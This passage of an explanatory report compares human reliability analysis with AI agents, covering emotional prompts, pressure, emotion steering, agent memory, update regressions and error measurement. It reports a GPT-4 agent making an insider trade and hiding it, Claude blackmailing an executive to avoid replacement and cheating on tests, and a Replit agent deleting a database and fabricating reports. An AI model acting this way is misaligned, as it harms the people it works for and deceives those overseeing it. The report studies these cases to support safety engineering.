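
Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested six emotions on six benchmarks, using three open models with the temperature set to zero. They put a short sentence before each question, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", and left the question unchanged. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases. It varied more on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

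They also ran a more detailed test on school mathematics problems, in which they sometimes paraphrased the question itself, with a different version for each emotion. The results for fear, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Model | Original question | Frightened sentence first | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0 | 95.1 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7 | 93.3 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
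| Qwen3 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 89.8 |

On average, the sentence expressing fear lowered the models' scores by 0.4 percentage points, and the paraphrase lowered them by 3.3. Some of the paraphrases may have garbled the problems. All four models lost about seven points on the surprise version, as we would expect if the rewriting had made the same problems unsolvable for all of them.

If emotional wording in a prompt acted like stress on a person, stronger wording should also do more harm, as higher stress does in THERP's table. Zhao and colleagues tested this on medical exam questions with three strengths of wording for each of six emotions, such as "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". Accuracy changed little, and stronger wording did not consistently lower it.

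These sentences express the user's feelings, so they are more like a colleague's fear than a threat to the operator. Newer models do react to a user's fear, at least in how they write. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compares answers to patients with a bulge in a brain artery, some of whom feared it would burst while others feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro Thinking opened with its recommendation in 30% of its answers to patients who feared the treatment. When patients feared a burst, it opened with its recommendation in only 4.5% of answers and with sympathy in 85%. GPT-5.4, however, showed almost no sympathy to either group.

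Praise may make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. In an experiment on a single model, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) found that joyful and encouraging prompts tended to raise accuracy but also increased sycophancy. This could matter if an engineer praises an agent and then asks it to check the engineer's work.

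### Single questions

As with neutral paraphrases, the average can stay steady while results on single questions change. The Wharton researchers found that a threat or tip could significantly change how often a model got a particular question right, but that it was hard to predict whether it would help or harm. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because an experimenter who tests 200 questions separately at the usual 5% threshold should expect about ten apparent effects even if the threat does nothing.

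Zhao and colleagues got round this problem by training a small program to choose one of the six emotions for each question. On new questions, its choices gave more reliable gains than any fixed emotion did on average, so the best prefix depends partly on the question, in a way a program can learn. But they did not test the same method with six unemotional sentences, so the gains may come from varied wording rather than emotion.

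A stress multiplier can't describe these effects because it raises every error probability, while these prefixes make errors more likely on some questions and less likely on others. An analyst could instead include the effects in the random term for wording.

### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

The best-known claim that a model can be stressed comes from Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. They gave GPT-4 a standard 20-item anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. GPT-4 scored about 31, which would mean little or no anxiety in a person. After a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it scored about 68, which would mean high anxiety. A relaxation text after the story brought the score down to about 44.

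Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the rise and the fall in all four. They then asked Claude, Gemini and Llama to predict the scores of a person who had read the same texts, and all three got the direction and rough size of both changes right. A model that has learned how people describe trauma and fill in questionnaires could therefore produce these scores without being in any state like anxiety. The match doesn't rule out such a state, since an anxious model would give the same answers.

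The relaxation texts lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than any of the forecasts, across repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a starting point for research on the model's internals, not as evidence of anxiety. They also cite a similar study by Wekenborg and colleagues, where a mindfulness text cut the models' emotion ratings by more than half even when they had read nothing upsetting beforehand, so the text evidently lowers the ratings whether or not there is distress to relieve.

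For a safety analysis, it matters more whether the "anxious" model makes more mistakes. The questionnaire doesn't measure this, and the University of Zurich, where some of the researchers work, said the effect on performance was still unknown when it announced the results.

### Deadlines, scarce resources and replacement

A prompt can also add pressure by changing the facts of the task. If a procedure takes four minutes and the tank will overflow in three, even a calm operator will fail unless they skip a step. This is why HRA methods treat available time and stress as separate factors.

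Telling an agent about a deadline is separate from enforcing one. If the prompt says "you have three minutes" but no program enforces the limit, the agent has as much time as before, though it may still skip checks. If a program halts the agent after three minutes without warning, the agent will work as usual and may not finish. An engineer could measure the effects of stating and enforcing a limit separately by testing all four combinations.

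In most agent tests of this kind, the pressure makes a rule harder to obey. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes harmless requests that become urgent and impossible to complete safely with the resources available, and argues that an agent trained to be helpful will then put the goal before the safety rule. *PropensityBench* (2025) raises the pressure in steps from 0 to 10, for example by shortening the time allowed, increasing the price of the approved tools or restricting the agent's communication with others. At level 10, the agent may have permanently missed the deadline. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a stock portfolio. Under pressure from its manager to perform, the agent made an illegal insider trade and hid its reasons when reporting to the manager.

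None of this requires stress. Even a calm trader might break the law because the demand for profit makes obeying it more expensive. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* gives a similar explanation, that training rewards both helpfulness and safety, and nothing stops helpfulness from taking priority when the two conflict. Under HRA these would be violations rather than slips, and a multiplier for stress would wrongly suggest a gentler prompt as the remedy, when a less demanding target might work better.

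An engineer could separate the two explanations by applying the same pressure to a task where obeying the rule doesn't interfere with the goal. A stressed operator would still make more slips, such as misreading a gauge. If an agent only trades the rule off against the goal, its performance should not drop.

### Steering a model towards desperation

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a list of numbers for each emotion, called a vector, which they could use to measure how strongly the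 model's activity at any moment resembles its activity during stories about that emotion.

The emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user wrote about taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous altered the vectors' activation. The "desperate" vector also rose during a long programming session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget and still had work to do.

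To find out whether these patterns affect behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted a vector while the model was working, which they call steering. In one test, an AI assistant reads in company emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which demands an impossible speed. The model can cheat by recognising the kind of list the tests use and applying a shortcut, which gives wrong answers on other lists. Steering had these effects:

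| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered most strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered most strongly towards it. The prompt text stayed the same, so changing the representation changed how often the model broke rules.

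Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so bad feelings don't simply cause bad behaviour. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced it, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, as if the model had lost its scruples. Steering towards "calm" had a drawback too, because it made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

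An analyst can draw only limited conclusions from these results. The blackmail test used an early version of the model, because the finished version recognised such scenarios as tests too often to blackmail anyone. The odds of blackmail rose about ninefold, from 0.28 to 2.57, which is more than SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for extreme stress. But steering strength is an experimental setting that an analyst can't infer from an agent's working conditions. The tests also measured rule-breaking, so they are little help in predicting misread numbers or forgotten steps.

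### Stress, imitation or wording?

A threat in a prompt might change a model's behaviour for any of three reasons, each of which predicts different results. The model might have something like a stress response, an internal change that disrupts its work in general. It might imitate how stressed people write and act. Or the threat might act like any other change of wording, with effects unrelated to its meaning.

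| Possible result | Stress response | Imitation | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences of the same length change as many answers as threats do | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Worse threats cause steadily more errors | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Pressure causes errors on unrelated, routine steps | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| The effect matches what people write about stress, even where real stressed people behave differently | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |

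Wording is the best explanation so far for how threats, praise and stress in a prompt affect accuracy on test questions. The effects are small on average, differ in direction from model to model and don't grow consistently with the strength of the emotion. A test with neutral sentences would give a firmer answer.

The prompt's wording can't explain the steering results, because the prompt stayed the same while "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects. Imitation can still explain them. The vectors came from stories about characters, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same ones for any speaker, not only the assistant. Steering may therefore make the model write the assistant as someone who does what desperate characters do in fiction. It is easy to get a model to play such a part. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, GPT-4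 wrote far more negative messages when told to imitate an anxious person than a calm one, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on that of emotional people, and say it doesn't imply that the model feels anything. They also found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity. The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, although the model can look back at earlier ones in its context. A stressed operator's cortisol, by contrast, stays raised whatever the operator is reading.

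A useful next experiment would be to steer a model towards "desperate" and then have it read gauges or copy valve numbers, with no rule to break and nothing at stake. If its error rate rose as it does for frightened operators, that would strengthen the case for a stress response. If it cheated more on other tasks but copied numbers as accurately as before, imitation would be the better explanation.

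The most informative tests measure responses that a model could not have learned from written descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught three groups of people to fear a picture of a face. One group received shocks, another watched someone else receive them, and the third was only told to expect them. When people could see the face clearly, all three groups reacted to it, as measured by skin conductance. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the third group no longer reacted. A threat in a prompt is similar to what the third group was told. An engineer could instead put an agent under pressure through events, such as repeated tool failures, and measure a response that nobody has written about. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce similar states in them, and found that no study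 of a model trained on text had tested whether the model was just continuing what it had read.

### The agent that said it panicked

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a company founder's database. When pushed for an explanation, it replied that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to Tom's Hardware. At first this looks like a clear case of stress. If a human operator said the same after an accident, an investigator would take it seriously and look at the alarms and the workload.

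The agent's other statements are a reason to doubt its account of its own state. The founder, Jason Lemkin, said that it had fabricated reports and user data and had told him that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). But The Stack found that Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and Replit's chief executive said that the company had backups, according to California Insider. The agent therefore seems to have been wrong about something that anyone could look up.

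The explanation also came after the deletion, in reply to an angry customer. People who have caused a disaster often say that they panicked, so a model trained on their words would be likely to write the same, whatever had caused the deletion. When a human operator says it, there may be other evidence of panic, such as the operator's memory of a racing heart or a colleague who saw their hands shaking.

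Calm written reasoning does not prove that a model is unaffected by something like stress. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered their model towards "desperate" in a programming task, it cheated every time, but its written reasoning showed no emotion. Steering it away from "calm" also led to cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters.

An investigator with the full log and the model's weights could do better than ask the agent. The investigator could use the same kind of rerun that can separate a slip from a mistake, but with any urgent or alarming messages reworded neutrally, to see how often the agent still deletes the database. The investigator could also measure the "desperate" vector throughout the log. If it was high before the agent sent the command, something like panic may have contributed to the deletion. If it rose only when Lemkin demanded an explanation, the panic was part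 of the apology.

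## How do operators and deployed models learn and change?

An investigator who reruns an incident six months later needs the model version the agent was using, and the supplier may have replaced it by then. A human operator will also have changed in that time, but usually only a little. In both cases, an analyst has to know how long an old error record still applies.

### How people gain and lose skill

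With practice, people get faster and make fewer errors, but each further hour helps less. Psychologists often fit the average time per attempt with a power law:

time = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of the attempt, a is the time the first attempt took, and b measures how quickly people improve. If b is 0.3, every doubling of N cuts the time by 19%, whether from one attempt to two or from 1,000 to 2,000. Individual learners may follow a different curve, because averaging people who improve at different speeds can itself produce something like a power law.

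Operators get little practice at emergencies on ordinary shifts, so they rehearse them on simulators. In the United States, the NRC licenses each reactor operator for six years, after a written exam and a practical test. To keep the licence, the operator must retrain in cycles of up to two years and pass a practical test every year. The operator must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who works fewer must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the job.

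The minimum number of shifts makes sense because skills fade without use. People forget the steps of a rarely used procedure sooner than a continuous skill such as steering, and people trained in resuscitation perform measurably worse within months of the course. Regular shifts may not prevent this if automatic equipment performs most of the tasks.

SPAR-H reduces all this to one rating. Less than six months of experience and training counts as low, which multiplies the error probability by 10 for diagnosis and by 3 for action. Extensive experience halves the probability for both. THERP also separates novices from skilled operators at six months. HEART has separate multipliers for the person and the situation, up to 3 for an inexperienced operator and up to 17 for an important situation that is rare or new.

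### Learning with fixed weights

A deployed model's weights usually stay the same until the supplier releases a new version, but an agent can adapt through its context. A developer can add worked examples to the prompt, the agent can write notes for later sessions, and a program can save past runs and retrieve the ones most like the current task.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents save their own runs to memory. Three agents, all based on the small model GPT-4o-mini, answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. Each started with 100 to 180 saved examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks they got right under four rules for adding to memory.

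| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving every run made two of the agents clearly worse than saving none. The hospital agent added about 2,300 runs to its 100 original examples, and since it got only 13% of its tasks right, about 2,000 of the additions were wrong. Saving only correct runs more than doubled its accuracy, but someone has to check which runs are correct. When a language model did the checking, the hospital agent improved but the driving agent got worse.

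A simple calculation shows why checking matters. Suppose an agent copies the most similar saved run on a fraction f of its tasks and works out the rest for itself with error rate b. If it saves every run, its error rate settles at the value e for which

e = f × e + (1 − f) × b

which gives e = b. Copying leaves the average unchanged, but a wrong record now causes the same error every time a similar task comes up. If the agent saves only correct runs, its error rate falls to (1 − f) × b. With b = 0.10 and f = 0.6, that is 0.04 instead of 0.10. Xiong and colleagues observed that agents can also amplify the errors they copy, which would push the rate above b.

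The form of the memory matters too. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave three open models ten rounds of practice at household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments, all simulated in text, then tested them on new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents succeeded 41% of the time without memory, 49% with general rules drawn from their past runs, and 54% with records of the runs themselves. The success rate was highest, at 60%, when agents could use the records to write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards.

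Despite the paper's title, stored rules beat having no memory in all nine combinations. The other designs did not always beat having no memory. When Llama 4 Scout kept its guidance for household tasks instead of discarding it, its success rate fell from 55% to 27%, slightly below the 29% it achieved without memory.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent can relearn a faulty rule that has been deleted. The agent follows the rule, the record of that run contains the error, and the agent later derives a new rule with the same error from the record. Their evidence is a correlation between earlier and later rules, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. Operators can preserve a bad habit in much the same way, when trainees copy a colleague's shortcut and keep using it after the colleague leaves.

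Stronger models seem to make better use of memory. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents extract short lessons from their runs in a simulated set of everyday apps and merge them into guidelines. They conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that a strong model keeps improving as guidelines accumulate. With all 191 guidelines, DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate rose by 9.5 percentage points. Its score for completing every variant of a task rose by 16.1 points, so it also became more consistent.

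Agents improve less on harder professional work. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), each task has five levels. Agents must pass one level to unlock the next, and later levels build on earlier ones. Across 17 combinations of leading models and software, feedback and the chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 points. The best system finished all five levels in only 23.3% of tasks. Some agents also get worse over a long series of tasks. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of agents and reports that standard memory designs were more prone to this decline than its own design, which consolidates what the agents store.

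### What would count as experience?

Six months in a control room give an operator practice, knowledge of the plant and perhaps a few unusual events. An agent can have one of these without the others. Its training text may have covered the type of task thoroughly but not mentioned the particular plant. An agent gains from time on the job only if a program stores something from it, so SPAR-H's six-month threshold has no meaning for agents.

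HEART's distinction between an inexperienced person and an unfamiliar situation is more useful. An analyst could count the checked records in the agent's memory that resemble the task at hand. But having more of them won't always help. Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembles a saved one, the more closely the agent's output follows the saved output. If the saved run was wrong, or if the new case differs in one vital detail, the saved run makes an error more likely.

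It may be better to rate an agent's stored memory as a procedure than as experience. The memory is a document that the agent consults. An engineer can read it, correct it and give it to a new agent, but can't do the same with an operator's memory. The engineer can also measure its effect by running the agent with and without it. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) plots learning curves over repeated attempts at unfamiliar games for eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A similar curve for a company's own agent and task would show how much practice the agent needs before its error rate stops falling.

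Memory also makes copies of a model less alike. If agents at two plants each save records of their own runs, those records will differ after a few months and the agents' error rates may differ too, so a test of one agent no longer covers the other.

### Negative flips

An update can change every copy of a model on the same day. Suppliers usually report the change in average accuracy, which does not show how many tasks the model newly solves and how many it newly fails. For example, a new version might solve 920 of 1,000 tasks, up from 900, but have 40 negative flips, which are tasks that the old version solved and the new one fails.

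| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The net gain of 20 tasks comes from 60 improvements and 40 losses. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the losses by all the tasks, which gives a negative flip rate of 4.0%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the tasks that the old version solved, which gives 4.4%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the flip rate by the new version's error rate. Here that gives one half, because the old version solved 40 of the 80 tasks that the new version fails.

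For a company, the losses may matter more than the gains. Suppose it knew which 100 tasks the old version failed and had given them to its staff, so the agent had no failures on the 900 tasks it still handled. If the company installs the update without reassigning tasks, the agent will fail 40 of those 900. The number of failures that reach customers will rise from zero to 40, even though the update reduced the model's total failures from 100 to 80.

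### Measured flip rates

Sheng and Lu examined five updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every update. On a larger set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those, or at least 6% in every update.

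These counts come from one run per problem, so some flips may involve problems that the old version could only just solve. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each version 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but while results reliably improved on 306 questions, they reliably worsened on 254. For half of these changed questions, the number of correct answers out of ten moved by at least nine. Cacioli checked the results against chance and found that randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many losses. But that check appears to test only the balance between gains and losses, and a change of nine answers in ten is too large to be sampling noise.

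A modest update can still be unsafe. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that flip rates reached more than 60% in some updates of older models, and that flips were more common where the overall gain was smaller. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may have different flip rates.

### When deployed systems changed

The best-known early case comes from Chen and colleagues' study of GPT-4. As Cacioli recounts, the model's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Chen and colleagues attributed the drop partly to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. An agent whose prompt relied on that instruction could have become much less accurate even though the company running it had changed nothing.

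In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

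The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. A model can become more flattering and still do as well as before on mathematics and coding problems, so counting negative flips on such problems would probably have missed the change too.

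A model can also get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that degraded some of Claude's answers in August 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in traffic distribution on 29 August, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third, in a compiler, could remove the most probable token from consideration.

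Two copies with the same weights could therefore have different error rates at the same time. The faults also affected some users more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same wrong server. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

A similar case followed in 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the surrounding product:

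| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default amount of reasoning, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| Fault that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

The deletion fault affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. After the idle period, the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users noticed forgetfulness and repetition. The fault had got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who used the product. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop. Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface instead of Claude Code were unaffected.

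### When an error record expires

Last year's record of an operator's errors still helps predict this year's, because most changes in skill are gradual. An illness or a new control panel can cause a sudden change, but the employer will often know about it. A model's record can become much less useful for prediction on the day the model is updated.

Suppose an agent has done a task 1,000 times without a failure. With 95% confidence, its error probability is below about 0.3%. The supplier then installs the update from the example above, which broke 40 of the 900 tasks that the old version could do. If nothing distinguishes this task from the other 899, the chance that the update broke it is 4.4%, about 15 times the old upper limit. Another 10,000 successful runs on the old version would not change that chance.

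A long record of success might mean that the task is easy and unlikely to flip. Sheng and Lu tested a related idea, that flips are concentrated among the answers the old model was least confident about. This held for multiple-choice questions, but on HumanEval the old model's confidence was little better than chance at identifying flips.

A company can keep its record valid by staying with the old model version for as long as the supplier offers it, or indefinitely if it has its own copy of the weights. No employer can keep an operator's skill from changing. But the infrastructure faults and the changes to Claude Code show that fixed weights aren't enough to keep the record valid. It applies to a complete configuration, so a change to the serving software, reasoning setting, instructions, tools or any stored memory can also invalidate it.

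### Requalification after an update

An operator's licence exam covers only a sample of what the operator needs to know. This works reasonably well for someone who passed a year ago and has changed little since. After a model update, testing a sample of tasks is a good way to estimate how many have flipped, but a poor way to find out which ones. An engineer who tests 100 of the 900 tasks in the example has a 99% chance of seeing at least one flip, but will find on average only four or five of the 40. The engineer therefore has to retest every task where a failure would be dangerous and compare the results task by task.

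One run per task is too few to identify reliably what a model update has changed. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli found that single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed, and that a quarter of the apparent changes were not reliable. Three runs per question were enough to make the results highly repeatable for the benchmark as a whole, though a critical task may need many more.

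The tests should include the tasks that the old version failed. Some of the safeguards for those tasks may no longer be necessary, and others may depend on errors looking the way they used to. If the agent has a memory, the engineer should test the new version with the old version's notes. Jayaram and colleagues' results suggest that the new version might benefit from more notes or from fewer.

The engineer also has to test the whole configuration together, since OpenAI's changes looked harmless separately and Anthropic's instruction to be brief did damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Test sessions should resemble real ones, including long sessions and sessions resumed after a break. A test that always started a new session would have missed the fault that deleted Claude Code's reasoning.

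Accuracy on tasks isn't enough either. OpenAI has added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over behavioural problems even if the evidence is only qualitative. An examiner may similarly fail a candidate who has good marks but a dangerous attitude. OpenAI's approach relies on someone thinking to test for the right behaviour, or on the company acting when an experienced tester says something feels wrong.

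An engineer could also keep the old version for the tasks most likely to have flipped. Sheng and Lu tried this by using signals such as the new model's confidence to pick the riskiest 10% of requests and sending those back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The old model generally also fails some requests that the new one would have got right.

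Because tests before release will miss some problems, Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that could make Claude Code less capable. It had already decided, after the faults of 2025, to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. A plant could do the same by giving its agent a fixed set of test tasks every day, even if the supplier hasn't announced a change. It would also need to be able to restore the old version quickly enough for the work. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update took about 24 hours, which may be acceptable for a chatbot but not for an agent that starts cooling pumps.

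## Can an agent's error probability be measured better than a person's?

Human error probabilities come from plant records, simulator exercises and expert judgement. Plant records describe real work, but they usually omit the number of opportunities for error. A plant may record that an operator turned the wrong switch, but it rarely records how often operators turned the right one. An error that someone undoes at once may never be recorded. Serious emergencies are so rare that most crews never face one. Researchers can create emergencies in a simulator and count successes as well as failures, but only with the few crews available. Experts estimate the remaining values, and Swain and Guttmann relied on their own judgement for many of those in THERP's tables.

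### Predictions against crews

Earlier benchmarks of HRA methods mainly compared the methods with each other, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. That study compared the methods' predictions with the performance of licensed crews, and NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports the results. Fourteen crews worked through simulated accidents at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. The crews didn't know the accidents in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance didn't know the predictions.

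The accidents were of two types, each with a simple and a complex version. In one type, a tube breaks in a steam generator, and the crew has to find out which generator is leaking and isolate it. In the complex version, the radiation readings that normally identify the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not complete the task as required. In the other type, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew has to start an emergency method of cooling the reactor before the generators boil dry.

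Predictions for the same action differed by up to about a factor of 100 for the tube ruptures and about a factor of ten for the loss of water, even with the highest and lowest values excluded. No method gave consistently cautious or optimistic predictions. As a group, the analysts recognised roughly which actions were hardest, but many underestimated how hard. One team gave an error probability of 0.025 for an action that every crew failed. Another gave 0.02 for isolating the leaking generator without the radiation readings. At that probability, the chance of seven or more failures among 14 independent crews would have been about four in a billion.

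The analysts were too pessimistic about dependence, the increase in the chance of a second failure after a first. Most teams of analysts used THERP's formulas to account for it. In the complex version, seven of the ten crews with usable results failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry, but all seven then started it in time to protect the reactor core. New information had probably corrected their picture of the situation. Seven crews are too few to say much more than that, since all seven would still succeed 7% of the time if one team's predicted failure probability of 0.312 were correct.

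A follow-up in the United States gave each of four methods to two teams, to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. In *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) report that estimates from teams using the same method mostly differed by a factor of ten or less, with SPAR-H less consistent than the other three. The analysts often had to decide for themselves how to rate a shaping factor or whether to count the chance that operators would recover from an error. All of them correctly identified which action was easiest, but they disagreed greatly about its error probability, which suggests that HRA has no agreed baseline for good conditions. All four crews failed at the hardest action, and many teams had again predicted too low an error probability.

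These studies are weaker evidence against low predicted error probabilities for easy actions than against high predictions, or low predictions for hard actions. If no crew fails in 14 attempts, the NRC puts the error probability between 0.0001 and 0.13. The crews also used screens instead of the conventional panels in their own plant, although they trained on the new interface first.

### Replaying an agent

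If an agent's program clears its context and memory, the agent starts each run in the same state, so an engineer can repeat a simulated emergency thousands of times and change one condition at a time. Repeated tests of people are harder to compare, because a crew will handle an emergency differently the second time, and a different crew has different skills.

Suppose an agent's error probability is 1% with a clear procedure and 5% with an ambiguous one. An engineer who runs each version 3,000 times will see about 30 failures with the clear procedure and 150 with the ambiguous one, enough to measure the effect of the ambiguity fairly well. If 14 crews try each version with the same error probabilities, the expected numbers of failures are 0.14 and 0.7, so most likely no crew fails on the clear version and at most one fails on the ambiguous one.

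The engineer also has a log of every step, and can use it to find out whether a success was partly luck. In the Halden simulator, three crews started the emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry, but two of them did so for the wrong reason. They had let the pressure in the reactor rise, which triggered a separate instruction to start the cooling. The researchers learned this from recordings, interviews and operator logs. A program can check thousands of an agent's logs for the reading that should have prompted the action.

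### What 3,000 clean runs show

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.001, which is SPAR-H's default for a simple action. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.0016. Getting the same evidence about people would take 3,000 crews.

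The calculation changes if the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given scenario, 29 of the 30 runs of that scenario add no information. The engineer has then tested only 100 cases, and the bound for a new scenario is 3/100, or 0.03.

Most agents will be somewhere between this extreme and full independence. If r is the correlation between failures on repeats of the same scenario, 30 repeats count as roughly 30 / (1 + 29r) independent runs. This is the same formula used to calculate that ten copies of a model were equivalent to 1.4 forecasters.

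| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent runs | Approximate upper bound for a new scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 194 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.03 |

An engineer who has seen no failures can't tell which row applies, because r describes how failures cluster. Without other evidence, the last row is the cautious choice.

Some evidence points towards that row. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 257 short programming problems. It solved 47.1% in one attempt and 49.4% within three. If failures had been independent and equally likely on every problem, three attempts would have solved 85%. The extra attempts solved only about 4% of the problems that the first had failed, so nearly all the failures were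 systematic. Some of the problems may have been faulty, which would also make failures repeat.

Repeating a scenario is useful when the agent will face that exact scenario at work. Thirty runs without an error put the error probability for it below about 10%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. The engineer needs more scenarios, which differ in ways that matter, to learn about situations the agent hasn't met. A thousand versions of one alarm with different valve numbers may all depend on the same piece of reasoning, and a thousand scenarios with the same instructions don't show how the agent would respond to other wordings. All these results no longer apply once the supplier updates the model.

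### The operational profile

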